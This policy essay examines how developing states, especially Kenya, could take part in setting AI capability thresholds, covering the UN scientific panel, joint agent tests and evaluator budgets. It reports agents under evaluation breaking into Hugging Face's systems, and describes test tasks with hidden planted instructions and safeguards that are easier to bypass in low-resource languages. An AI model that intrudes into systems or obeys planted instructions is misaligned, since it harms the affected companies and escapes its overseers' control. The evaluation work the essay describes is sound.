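The largest developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish safety frameworks that name dangerous abilities and set out what the company will do if a model gains them. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, required extra safeguards before release if a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. The company chooses the threshold, designs most of the tests and judges the results. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that developers had begun to hold back models that crossed company thresholds, but without standard evaluations or any outside check. American and Chinese institutions produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025, so most governments have no such developer to regulate at home.

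The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Regulators can estimate the number of operations before anyone has tested the model, but it is only a rough guide to what the model can do. The European Commission can change the threshold or apply the same rules to models below it. Governments outside the EU have no vote on these decisions, although people in their countries use the same models.

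The United States has no threshold in federal law, but its government can stop a company from offering a model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for customers worldwide. It reversed the order after 18 days (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, 2026).

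Britain relies on its AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models and advises on their risks. Government testers mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. But the EU, the United States and Britain have laws, staff or markets that make a developer answer their questions, and few developing states do.

None of the international bodies that include developing states can oblige a company to do anything:

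| Body | Developing-state members | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 17 of 40 experts, serving as individuals | Write and agree assessments |
| International AI Safety Report | Advisers whom governments nominate | Comment on drafts |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Every developing state in the UN | Speak, and provide one of two co-chairs |
| AI Capacity Development Network | Universities and AI centres | Share training, data and computing |
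| The Network | Kenya | Help to prepare and mark joint tests, and agree guidance |

### The UN's scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the closest equivalent to the IPCC, although it is much smaller and works faster. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gave it 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer. The Panel must produce one summary report a year and can add shorter briefs when it sees a need. It can describe the evidence but not prescribe policy, and its remit excludes military uses of AI.

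The UN Secretary-General chose the 40 nominees from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies, the Inquirer reports. The Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, though two Americans sit on the Panel. The American delegate said Washington would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

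IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists the members' countries. Of the 40 members, 17 came from countries that the World Bank classified at the time as low- or middle-income. Eight members came from Africa, one each from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda, and none came from Kenya. Africa's one-fifth share of the Panel is slightly higher than its share of authors in the IPCC's Working Group II.

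As with IPCC authors, members do not always work in their country of nationality. Rita Orji, listed under Nigeria, teaches at Dalhousie University in Canada, and Adji Bousso Dieng, listed under Senegal, teaches at Princeton. Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende works at Makerere University in Uganda and Vukosi Marivate at the University of Pretoria. All four may understand how AI affects people in Africa, but only Nakatumba-Nabende and Marivate add to the technical capacity of an African university.

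Governments have less control over this Panel than over the IPCC. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating experts and a loose link through which they could guide the Panel's administration. Rich countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Under the final resolution, a government can nominate candidates, vote on the list and question the co-chairs in the Assembly up to twice a year.

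This arrangement protects the Panel from pressure by powerful governments. But it also removes the line-by-line approval of summaries, a stage at which developing states have real influence in the IPCC. A state whose citizen sits on the Panel has no seat there itself, and the member has promised not to take instructions from any government.

One of the Panel's two co-chairs, who have a drafting role, must come from a developing country. The first co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist from the Philippines, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. Because governments did not agree detailed procedures, the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to work out how the Panel selects evidence, reviews drafts and settles disagreements. This gives Ressa a say in rules that will affect every later report. Oweke thinks the Panel has wide freedom as a result, but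 that the task is difficult for people who mostly meet online and know little of UN politics.

The Panel's funding is less certain. The resolution told the UN to support the Panel "within existing resources" and left travel support for people from developing countries to donations. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, paid for the first report. Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel did not publish the amounts or conditions of these donations. They see no evidence that the donors captured the Panel, but would prefer pooled contributions, so that no one can link a particular government's money to a particular output. The Codex trust fund also relied on donations, and ran out of money two years early.

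The workload was heavy from the start. Between its first meeting in March 2026 and its preliminary report on 1 July, the Panel met for three days in Madrid and held more than 60 online meetings, or four to five a week, though presumably few members attended them all. The resolution requires members to take a substantial part in meetings, drafting and reviewing, but does not provide for paying them or their employers. IPCC authors from poorer universities struggled to find time under the same arrangement.

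### What the Panel has produced

The preliminary report gives considerable space to the concerns of poorer countries. It describes translation software that turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, and notes that safeguards designed elsewhere may miss a mobile money scam in an East African language. It cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global south, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. It suggests that national or regional AI safety institutes and secondments for regulators could help.

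African members may have brought in some of these points, but outsiders cannot check. Tucker and colleagues asked the Panel to publish meeting summaries and its responses to expert comments, and to show where members disagreed instead of presenting a smooth consensus. They also thought the report put frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of the harms that existing systems cause, as some of the Panel's most prominent members do in their research. If so, those members may have set the priorities. But members from developing states could have wanted the same emphasis, since the Panel considers the global south especially vulnerable to AI misuse.

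The Panel can also respond to events quickly. During the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 21 September the Panel published a brief on the incident, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). It concluded that three conditions for losing control of an AI system had come together outside a laboratory: a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allowed it to do so. A delegate in New York could read the brief within weeks of the incident, whereas an IPCC assessment cycle takes six or seven years. However, Oweke notes that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

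The Panel's mandate limits it to reviewing existing research, so it depends on tests that others have run. Most studies of AI's effects come from rich, English-speaking countries. The IPCC has the same problem with emissions scenarios. A body that set thresholds would need its own test results or access to someone else's.

### Advisers, delegates and trainers

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, grew out of a summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. About 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated advisers for the first full edition, published in January 2025. The countries included Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. The advisers comment on drafts, but a separate team under Bengio, mostly researchers at institutions in rich countries, writes the text, so developing states have a formal seat but little role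 in writing it.

Besides their chair, the two bodies share Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras, who advised on the Safety Report and is a member of the UN Panel. The Panel's preliminary report relies on the 2026 edition of the Safety Report for several of its main points, including that evidence of a danger may arrive too late to act on. An adviser who improves a passage in the Safety Report may therefore influence the UN's assessment as well, but the Panel may also miss problems that the Safety Report's writers overlook.

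All UN member states can attend the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first meeting the UN scheduled for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva. Companies, academics and campaigners also take part, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). The meeting lasts at most two days a year. If half of two eight-hour days went to speeches by the 193 member states, each would have about two and a half minutes.

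The Dialogue's two co-chairs, one from a developing country, have more influence than its speakers because they choose the main topics and write the summary. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027, will also consult governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. These understandings will feed into a UN review of the Global Digital Compact, its 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. Developing states could use the consultations to ask for common thresholds, although the resolution does not give the Dialogue power to adopt any.

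The day before the Dialogue, AI centres from four continents launched the AI Capacity Development Network in Geneva with UN support. Kenya's founding member is a centre at Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology (JKUAT). According to JKUAT, the members plan to share training, AI models, datasets and computing power, and to help countries write policy for national AI centres. They intend to rely on in-kind contributions from universities, governments, companies and development agencies.

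Shared computing would help a university that cannot afford to test models. But the donor decides what to give, as with the UN's free staff. A company may offer credits for its own cloud service when the university needs money to pay someone to mark test results. Training can prepare people to serve on a threshold body, but this network does not give their governments a seat on one.

### The Network: the body closest to the tests

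The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) has fewer members but works more closely with AI models. It has had the same ten members since it first met, in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Kenya is the only African member and the only member the World Bank does not class as high-income.

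The network's members first called it the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They dropped "safety" from the name after meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name reflects a focus on measuring what AI systems can do, which leaves governments to decide how much risk to accept.

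That focus still matters for thresholds. An evaluator who asks a model a question once and gets a poor answer may conclude that it lacks a dangerous ability, while another may find that ability by giving the model tools, better instructions and several attempts. Specialists call this elicitation, and advice on doing it well influences which models appear to cross a threshold.

In February 2026 the Network published a list of practices for automated tests that its members had agreed on, along with some questions they had not settled. It had completed its first full guidance document by a meeting in Seoul that July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is voluntary and intended for outside evaluators. It covers choosing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), making results comparable, eliciting a model's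 abilities, and keeping records.

The guidance builds on earlier publications, notably one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the February agreement also matched much of what the American centre was already doing, and the centre will use the Network to "advocate for U.S. interests". Every government does this in international bodies, but the United States brought a draft. Büthe and Mattli found that early, well-organised countries had the same advantage in ISO and the IEC.

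Members have also written papers on questions the guidance leaves open. AISI listed three at the time of the Seoul meeting. Singapore's was on testing whole AI systems and not only the models inside them, Canada's was on what evaluators should publish, and France's was on what to prioritize when time, computing power and staff are short. Kenya's evaluators probably know a good deal about setting priorities under such shortages.

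### What Kenya has contributed

The Network's joint tests show most clearly what Kenya does as a member. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second test, which members presented in Paris in February 2025. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists Kenya among the participants. Members translated questions into ten languages, including Kiswahili, and put them to two models that anyone could download. They then reviewed the answers in the languages they knew, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The Network warned readers not to use the results to judge whether either model was safe to release.

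Kenya did more in the third test, which covered AI agents, systems that can use software tools to carry out a task. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of private information. The members gave two models 156 tasks in English and eight other languages, with simulated tools such as a payment service. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, while others were harmless but contained a trap, such as an instruction hidden in a file. An agent passed if it refused the harmful tasks and completed the harmless ones safely.

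Members adapted most of the tasks from public benchmarks. Kenya wrote ten new ones, about 6 per cent of the total, on frauds such as phishing and impersonation, and built the tools they needed. Every participant's language version could include these tasks. The joint report credits Kenya with the section on Kiswahili, which analyses how both agents performed and how well two other AI models judged them.

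The larger agent passed 51 per cent of the Kiswahili tasks, above its average of 46 per cent across all the languages, while the smaller one passed 20 per cent, below its average of 23. These results are therefore only weak evidence about whether AI is less safe in Kiswahili. The members ran each test only once, and a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks. Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern between languages.

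The findings on language and on the automated judges are more useful. The smaller agent strayed from Kiswahili in about a quarter of its responses, usually into English. On the fraud tasks, one AI judge disagreed with the Kenyan section's human markers about 30 per cent of the time and the other about 38 per cent. In Australia's comparison of English and Mandarin, the same judges disagreed with people on about 12 and 16 per cent of the English fraud tasks. Since the judges were usually more lenient than people, an automated test in Kiswahili would probably have passed some unsafe behaviour. A threshold that relied on such a test could miss a danger in East Africa that evaluators had caught in English.

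Kenya therefore had some influence, by changing what the Network tested and adding a finding relevant to its methods. But Singapore ran the main tests, wrote the marking guides and led the analysis. France and South Korea ran variations with other models or settings. Britain led the cybersecurity part, and only three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the tests for it, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Kenya's part needed knowledge of Kiswahili and careful marking more than computing power.

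This may be a sensible division of labour. Kenya could test large models without paying to run them, and Singapore gained coverage of a language that its own staff may not have spoken. But Singapore made most of the choices about method, which evaluators elsewhere can reuse.

### What stands behind Kenya's membership

The joint report refers to "Kenya AISI", as if Kenya had an institute like Britain's or Singapore's. Neither the report nor the Kenyan accounts of the membership identify such an institute or give its staff or budget. Seah and colleagues list 70 contributors without their countries, so readers cannot tell how many were on Kenya's team.

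Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy on technology, represented Kenya at the first meeting, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. JKUAT opened its centre, which it calls the national AI hub, in December 2025, more than a year after Kenya joined. The centre's leader signed the AI Capacity Development Network's agreement for both the university and Thigo's office, so the two evidently work together. JKUAT says the centre does education, research and policy advice, and does not mention testing advanced models.

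Other members have far greater resources. Britain gave the taskforce that became its institute an initial £100 million in 2023. For the third joint test, Australia drew on its national science agency and at least three other research organisations and companies, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025).

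Kenya has universities, three corporate research laboratories in Nairobi and a national AI strategy that runs to 2030. But *Shaping the national discourse on artificial intelligence* (Thiga, 2026) reports that most money for AI research in Kenya comes from foreign governments and multinational companies, and that a shortage of advanced AI experts is described in the strategy. Google and Microsoft are among the companies that fund or host Kenyan research, and both develop models that a Kenyan evaluator might have to judge. A grant to study farming need not compromise anyone, but a Kenyan testing team's findings would be easier to dismiss if the team depended on these companies.

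### India and China outside the Network

India announced an AI Safety Institute in January 2025, designed as a central hub that shares work among universities and other research institutions. The following month, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which also draws on existing institutions. Neither country was listed as a member of the Network in July 2026.

India did not take part in the Network's third exercise, but the Network included Hindi and Telugu among the eight languages it tested, relying on members' own staff who were fluent in them. The AI judges disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, which gave India a useful warning. The exercise also suggests that members might have found Kiswahili speakers without Kenya, perhaps among researchers who had moved abroad, but they would have been less likely to get the ten Kenyan fraud tasks.

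Staying outside the Network harms India less than it would harm Kenya. India has a large market and a big software industry, its experts already lead AI projects in SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI, and it hosted the 2026 AI Impact Summit, where the Network planned further talks. But as an outsider, India had no vote on the guidance that evaluators may apply to models in Hindi. China loses less than India by staying outside because it develops leading models and can test them at home. A smaller state without an institute has no place in the Network and no leading models of its own to test.

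### Does membership build capacity or lend legitimacy?

In *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*, Opoku describes Kenya's early positioning as a model for the rest of Africa. The joint tests offer some support for this view, because Kenya went from translating and reviewing other people's questions to writing tasks and analysing the results. Its staff worked with Singapore's marking guides and discussed difficult cases with other evaluators. Bhutan similarly learned to lead Codex work by working with India. Kenya also had the advantage of joining before the Network had agreed on any methods.

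Kenya's supporters also point to its diplomacy, sometimes overstating it. The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules* credits Kenya with co-facilitating the Global Digital Compact negotiations with Sweden, but Sweden's partner was Zambia. The newspaper is more accurate about the resolution on AI and the environment that Kenya led through the UN Environment Assembly in December 2025. Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates had its references to water and energy use removed. Other developing states have similarly put subjects on the agenda of larger bodies and lost part of the content.

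The sceptical view is that the other members gain more from Kenya's presence than Kenya does, because it lets the Network describe itself as bringing together institutes from around the world while nine rich members do most of the work. Kenya led neither the second nor the third joint test. It also wrote none of the three papers at the Seoul meeting, though this is weak evidence because six of the rich members wrote none either. The lack of staff and budget figures is a stronger reason for doubt. If Kenya has no salaried evaluators, the skills gained in each exercise could leave with the people who took part.

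The two readings can both be right, since Kenya may learn from the tests while the Network benefits from Kenya's name. The evidence for learning comes mostly from 2025, and the published record for 2026 shows little of Kenya's work. The Network's next guidance will pay particular attention to AI agents. Kenya has already written tasks on that subject, so the list of drafters should show whether Kenya's role has grown.

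## What would make a seat on an AI threshold body worth having?

Kenya has contributed knowledge of Kiswahili and careful marking to the Network's joint tests. A state challenging a proposed capability threshold would need more than that, because it would have to show that the number was badly chosen, much as Codex members do when they dispute a residue limit.

Governments may soon have such numbers to negotiate. At a summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown in November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to start talks on a framework for managing AI risks. It would include common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted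 governments to develop it within a year. Many would be newcomers, since 111 of the countries at July's Global Dialogue had never taken part in a discussion of AI before, according to Guterres.

Suppose the talks lead to a body that sets thresholds, and its first draft requires extra safeguards for any model that completes half of 100 hacking tasks. A member could question the draft by reading the test reports critically, judging how much the scores depended on the testers' effort, repeating a test or paying someone else to, or supplying evidence of harm at home.

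### Reading a test report

A model that would succeed half the time in the long run will usually score between 40% and 60% on a test of 100 tasks, so chance could decide whether it reaches a 50% threshold. Halving the width of that range takes four times as many tasks.

The tasks can also be faulty. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, describes a test of customer-service agents in which an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that compares AI agents, had to remove one agent set-up after its logs revealed a data leak. A delegate who sees only the final score can't find faults like these. A member therefore needs the full logs and someone trained to read them, but doesn't need computing power or access to the model.

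Trained evaluators are expensive. Britain's AI Security Institute mostly offers £65,000 to £145,000 a year, according to its job advert *Misuse Red Team*, which closed in September 2026. Ordinary civil-service pay covers only part of this. At the second-lowest level, the base salary is £47,355 and an allowance adds about £38,000 to £48,000. METR, a non-profit evaluator in California, offers $286,000 to $503,000 in its advert *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*. A ministry bound by a national pay scale would probably need an exemption as well as the money.

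### Judging the testers' effort

The number of attempts, one part of elicitation, can decide the result by itself. If a model has a chance p of completing a task each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that completes 10 per cent of the hacking tasks in one attempt would complete 34 per cent within four attempts and 57 per cent within eight. It would not reach the draft threshold after one attempt but would after eight.

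Repeated attempts at a task are not independent, because a model that lacks a skill tends to fail the same task every time. In the customer-service test, performance could fall from 60 per cent on a single run to 25 per cent when an agent had to succeed in all eight runs. If the runs had been independent and the tasks equally hard, the second figure would have been under 2 per cent. The hacking model's true chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts therefore lies between 10 and 57 per cent, and can only be determined by testing.

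The right measure of a model's success depends on the danger. A hacker can usually tell when a break-in has worked and can easily try again, so the best of several attempts is a fair measure. Someone following a model's instructions for growing a pathogen may not discover a mistake for weeks, so success at the first attempt matters more. A member of the body can make this argument without running a test.

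The software around the model matters too. On GAIA, a test for general AI assistants, one agent scored 28.5 per cent for $2,828, while another scored 57.6 per cent for $1,686. The two may have used different models, so the software may explain only part of the gap. Spending more did not reliably help, since extra reasoning lowered accuracy in most of the Leaderboard's runs.

A rich institute can search far more widely than a small team for a set-up that works. Britain's institute, for example, recently ran agents for millions of steps to study the effect of extra computing power. But a small team that practises regularly on released models can still notice when a developer has tried only one obvious set-up.

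### Repeating a test, or paying someone to

Testing nine models on nine benchmarks cost the Leaderboard about $40,000, or just under $2 for each of 21,730 attempts. Running every test eight times to see how much the results vary would cost about $320,000. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500 for one run and over $75,000 for eight.

Evaluators can shorten simple question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 or more and still rank models in almost the same order. For agent tests, the factor is between two and three and a half. Even these shorter tests may not help with thresholds, because a test that ranks models correctly can still put a model on the wrong side of 50 per cent.

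Ben Cottier estimated in the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that thorough and timely testing might cost millions of dollars a year, but added that a given capability becomes much cheaper to run soon after it first appears. A poor state can therefore repeat a test cheaply if it waits. The delayed results are good enough for setting a threshold in advance, which members can do with last year's models, but they come too late for deciding whether a new model has crossed it.

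Computing power is less of an obstacle than its distribution suggests. Jason Slater told a workshop that roughly 30 countries, primarily the United States and China, hold most AI computing power, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Bridging the Compute Divide* (2025). Brazil has 0.2 per cent of the world's total, according to Digital Watch's *Bridging the Compute Divide*. But a state needs no chips to test a company's model over the internet, because the company runs the model and charges for each use. It does need chips, owned or rented, to test openly available models or to run tests in which agents train other models.

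The amounts are modest. In Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI*, Shikha Gitau puts Africa's need at 2.5 million hours of GPU (AI chip) time a year, or about 285 chips running nonstop. At $2.50 an hour, the price the Hugging Face article uses, that would cost about $6.3 million. The estimate may be low, since teams that have never had chips probably haven't planned projects that need them.

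A state can hire an outside organisation to run the test instead of building its own team, but few organisations can do it. METR says that it does not yet run evaluations at the scale, reliability and speed that regulation would require. France's institute, in its paper for the Network, advises evaluators with few resources to ask first what result would change a decision, and to begin with a light test. A small state following this advice would challenge a threshold only where a different result could change it.

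### Evidence of harm at home

Of the four, local evidence is the cheapest to produce and the hardest for others to supply. The UN's scientific panel published a brief on national AI capacity the day before the Bridgetown summit. UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises the panel's finding that users can bypass a model's safeguards more easily in some languages with little training data. The panel recommends evaluation sets written with native speakers. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel also says that data has the highest reuse value of any investment in AI capacity but currently attracts the least money.

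A state can also report past incidents, such as fraud on its mobile-money services or attacks on its banks. To do this, it needs records from banks, police and hospitals, which may prefer not to share them.

Such evidence matters more for some thresholds than others. A survey in Senegal cannot determine whether a model can design a pathogen, because that does not depend on the country. But it can show that a safeguard fails in Wolof, which would challenge a company's claim that it has made a model safe. It can also show that local banks use software old enough for a weaker model to break into, which might justify a lower threshold.

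| Ability | Staff | Computing | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a test report critically | One evaluator and one policy official | None | Full logs of the test |
| Judge the testers' effort | An evaluator with regular practice | Up to about $3,000 for one run of a test like GAIA | Released models |
| Repeat or commission a test | Two or more evaluators, or a contract | About $10,000 to $320,000 | Released models, or a company's consent before release |
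| Supply evidence of local harm | Native speakers and an official to collect records | Little | Released models |

### What is harder than in food or climate

Anyone can buy rice and test it for lead, but an AI developer decides who may test a model before release and how much they may see. The British institute's staff have early access to several leading models, while most governments see only the finished product. Governments can also cut off access. The American order against Anthropic in June 2026 would have stopped any foreign test of the two models it covered. A company that runs the model can also read evaluators' questions, unless it agrees not to.

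There is much less public evidence about AI than there is in climate science. According to The Next Web (2026), the UN panel's July report noted that companies still run many of the safety assessments of their own products. Evaluators commonly publish a single score and leave out the individual answers, so the next team has to pay to run the same test again.

Some evidence has to stay secret because publishing it could help attackers or let developers train models on the test questions, which would make later scores meaningless. Canada's institute, in its paper for the Network, wants evaluators to explain their aims and methods but withhold sensitive material on weapons and cyberattacks, as well as techniques for defeating safeguards. This leaves outsiders least able to check the evidence on the most serious dangers.

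The tests also go out of date quickly. METR's best-known measure is the length of task a model can complete, judged by how long a person would take. METR says the measure has almost reached its ceiling and expects to run a replacement over the next six to 18 months. Codex works slowly enough that officials can expect the methods they learn to last, but a three-year AI grant could easily train people on a test that nobody uses by the time the grant ends. Training should therefore concentrate on how to design and question tests.

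A state can collect data for AI thresholds faster than for food standards, which need data from two growing seasons. An evaluator in Dakar can test a released model in days, and the result is as good as one from London if the set-up is the same.

### An illustrative budget

The first column below is for one state that wants to use a seat fully, and the second is for ten states that share a testing team. Salaries, trips and hours are assumptions. An evaluator earns $60,000, about half the midpoint of the second-lowest British pay level at $1.33 to the pound, and two senior people in the shared team earn $120,000. The single state repeats two agent tests eight times each, at $3,000 a run. The shared team pays for the whole $320,000 exercise and rents 50,000 hours of chip time, or 2 per cent of Gitau's figure for Africa. To gather local evidence, speakers of two languages in each country write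 and translate tasks for 800 hours and mark answers for another 800, at $15 an hour.

| Yearly cost | One state | Ten states together |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 2: $120,000 | 8: $600,000 |
| Ministry officials | 1 full-time: $30,000 | 10 half-time: $150,000 |
| Pensions, offices and equipment (25% of pay) | $37,500 | $187,500 |
| Repeating tests | $48,000 | $320,000 |
| Rented chips | None | $125,000 |
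| Local evidence | $24,000 | $240,000 |
| Travel at $4,000 a trip | 8 trips: $32,000 | 34 trips: $136,000 |
| Total | $291,500 | $1,758,500 |
| Cost per state | $291,500 | $175,850 |

Pooling cuts the cost per state by about 40 per cent and gives each state a team of eight. Ten of the shared trips let every state keep its vote by sending its own delegate once a year.

The cost depends heavily on pay. If every evaluator earned $120,000, the single seat would cost $441,500 and the pooled seat about $2.2 million. At METR's lowest advertised salary, they would cost about $857,000 and $3.9 million. Neither budget includes a secure room for hazardous tests or access to unreleased models, and a state may not be able to buy that access at any price.

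A health or agriculture minister could fairly object that the money would do more good elsewhere. At the official's salary and overheads, $291,500 would also pay for seven food inspectors. The UN panel says countries can avoid many AI risks by building narrow tools or adapting open models, and that such tools have already brought documented benefits in health and farming.

People can still use the most powerful models to attack a country that avoids them. The evaluators needed for a seat could also check AI services that the government plans to buy. Even so, a small state with few other uses for two evaluators would find its own seat hard to justify. The shared seat, at about $176,000, is easier to justify, though it costs as much as four or five inspectors.

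States can get some protections without a seat. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the summit that a buyer's right to cut off a model in an emergency should be a condition of sale. Such a clause costs little if the seller agrees to it.

### Who would pay

The UN Secretary-General's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) suggests a much larger sum, a Global Fund for AI that would start with $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, the fund would help the least prepared countries acquire basic skills, data, computing and a national AI strategy. According to the report, 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no such strategy in 2024.

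A country at this basic level could join discussions of AI rules but would have few people able to question a test, so the fund would have to set money aside for evaluators. The report counts 92 countries as vulnerable because they are among the least developed, landlocked or small islands. Ten shared teams would cover them for about $17.6 million a year, or $70 million over four years. The four-year total is 7 per cent of the fund's lower figure.

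All the UN's funding proposals are voluntary. One would have large technology platforms donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. At the lower rate, $176 billion of transactions would pay for the ten teams. The UN's report compares this with the airline ticket charge that Unitaid, a global health agency, has used to raise over $2.5 billion since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year. The comparison makes the donations look more reliable than they are, because companies can stop donating when profits fall, just as governments stopped donating to the Codex Trust Fund before its phase-out. Assessed contributions from governments would be steadier. Under the UN scale, the largest payer would owe $3.9 million a year for the ten teams and the smallest $176.

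Progress on the Global AI Fund has been slow. Guterres set a $3 billion target in February 2026 (UN Geneva, 2026). The recommendations for the fund were still to come in July, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*, and in Bridgetown the fund was still a proposal. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the fund will need another advocate.

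Money from AI companies also raises the question of donor control. Tech Policy Press argues that the UN's reliance on private investment could deepen countries' dependence on the firms that already dominate AI. The danger is greater for evaluators than for schools or farm projects, because the donor may own the model being tested. Government money can raise the same question. Thiga reports that Kenya's AI research draws on a joint challenge fund with Britain, which coordinates the Network.

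The UN report proposes that the fund publish all contributions and decisions, use independent panels to assess projects, and include recipients on its steering committee. A threshold body's safeguards should go further. Companies could pay into the common pool, but they should have no say over which models the teams test or who does the testing. Free computing from a developer would be a poor substitute for cash because it would leave the evaluators dependent on the company's goodwill.

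### Secondments and guaranteed access

An evaluator who spent a year at an established institute would learn how good testers draw out a model's abilities. Under the budget's assumptions, the placement would cost about $115,000, with $75,000 for pay and overheads and $40,000 for living in London. It could start within a year.

The secondee would see only part of the British institute's work. The institute can hire almost any nationality for technical work, but the usual security clearances require at least two years' recent residence in Britain, and the highest requires ten or more, according to UK AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. The clearance needed for work on chemical and biological risks is "largely restricted to UK nationals", according to a job advert, IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*. A foreign official could learn a lot from tests of fraud or software agents,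 but would have no part in the work on weapons. The institute might also hire the secondee, at several times what a ministry could pay.

These restrictions are reasonable, because every extra person who sees a dangerous test could leak it, and a small team with weak computer security is an easy target for thieves. Sealed tests would reduce the risk. A state would send its own tasks to an institute that already had access, and the institute would run them on the model and return the answers. The state would never hold the model or the institute's secret questions. It would still have to trust that the institute had tried hard enough, unless the institute also returned the logs.

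Network membership could provide this if members agreed to run each other's tasks and share full logs. Kenya's fraud tasks suggest that a small member can write usable ones. This would be the fastest remedy because it needs an agreement among ten members instead of a new institution. It would also cost little extra for a state that already had evaluators.

The obstacle is that the Network's guidance is not binding, and companies decide which institutes see their unreleased models. Politics could also limit who can join, since NIST says the American centre participates partly to "counter authoritarian influence".

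Big markets such as the EU could help by making access for approved foreign evaluators a condition of sale, which Barbados could not do alone. In a message to the Bridgetown summit, President Macron of France similarly argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before entering a market.

### A shared centre and reserved roles

A regional testing centre would turn the second column of the budget into a permanent institution. Several groups have proposed parts of one. Encode Justice (2025), a youth campaign group, called for a feasibility study of AI safety institutes in the global south. Participants in Bridgetown wanted regional pools of chips, and according to Third World Network, civil-society coalitions have asked for a global public computing facility that would link research centres. At India's AI summit in February 2026, a Global South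 Network for Trustworthy AI began work on shared ways of testing AI systems, as Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South* reports. Microsoft and other companies promised the network infrastructure and data, so it will soon have to address donor control.

The centre would probably take two or three years to hire staff and earn other institutes' trust. Its host country would gain most of the jobs and might come to set the centre's priorities. Members could limit the host's influence by choosing the tests together and rotating the director's post. They would also need to agree what happens when their interests differ, for instance if one member wants to attract an AI company that the others want to restrict.

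Reserving some drafting roles for developing states would cost the body almost nothing and could start with its next appointments. South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) calls for a substantive part in setting safety approaches and evaluation frameworks. A drafting role provides this more directly than a vote.

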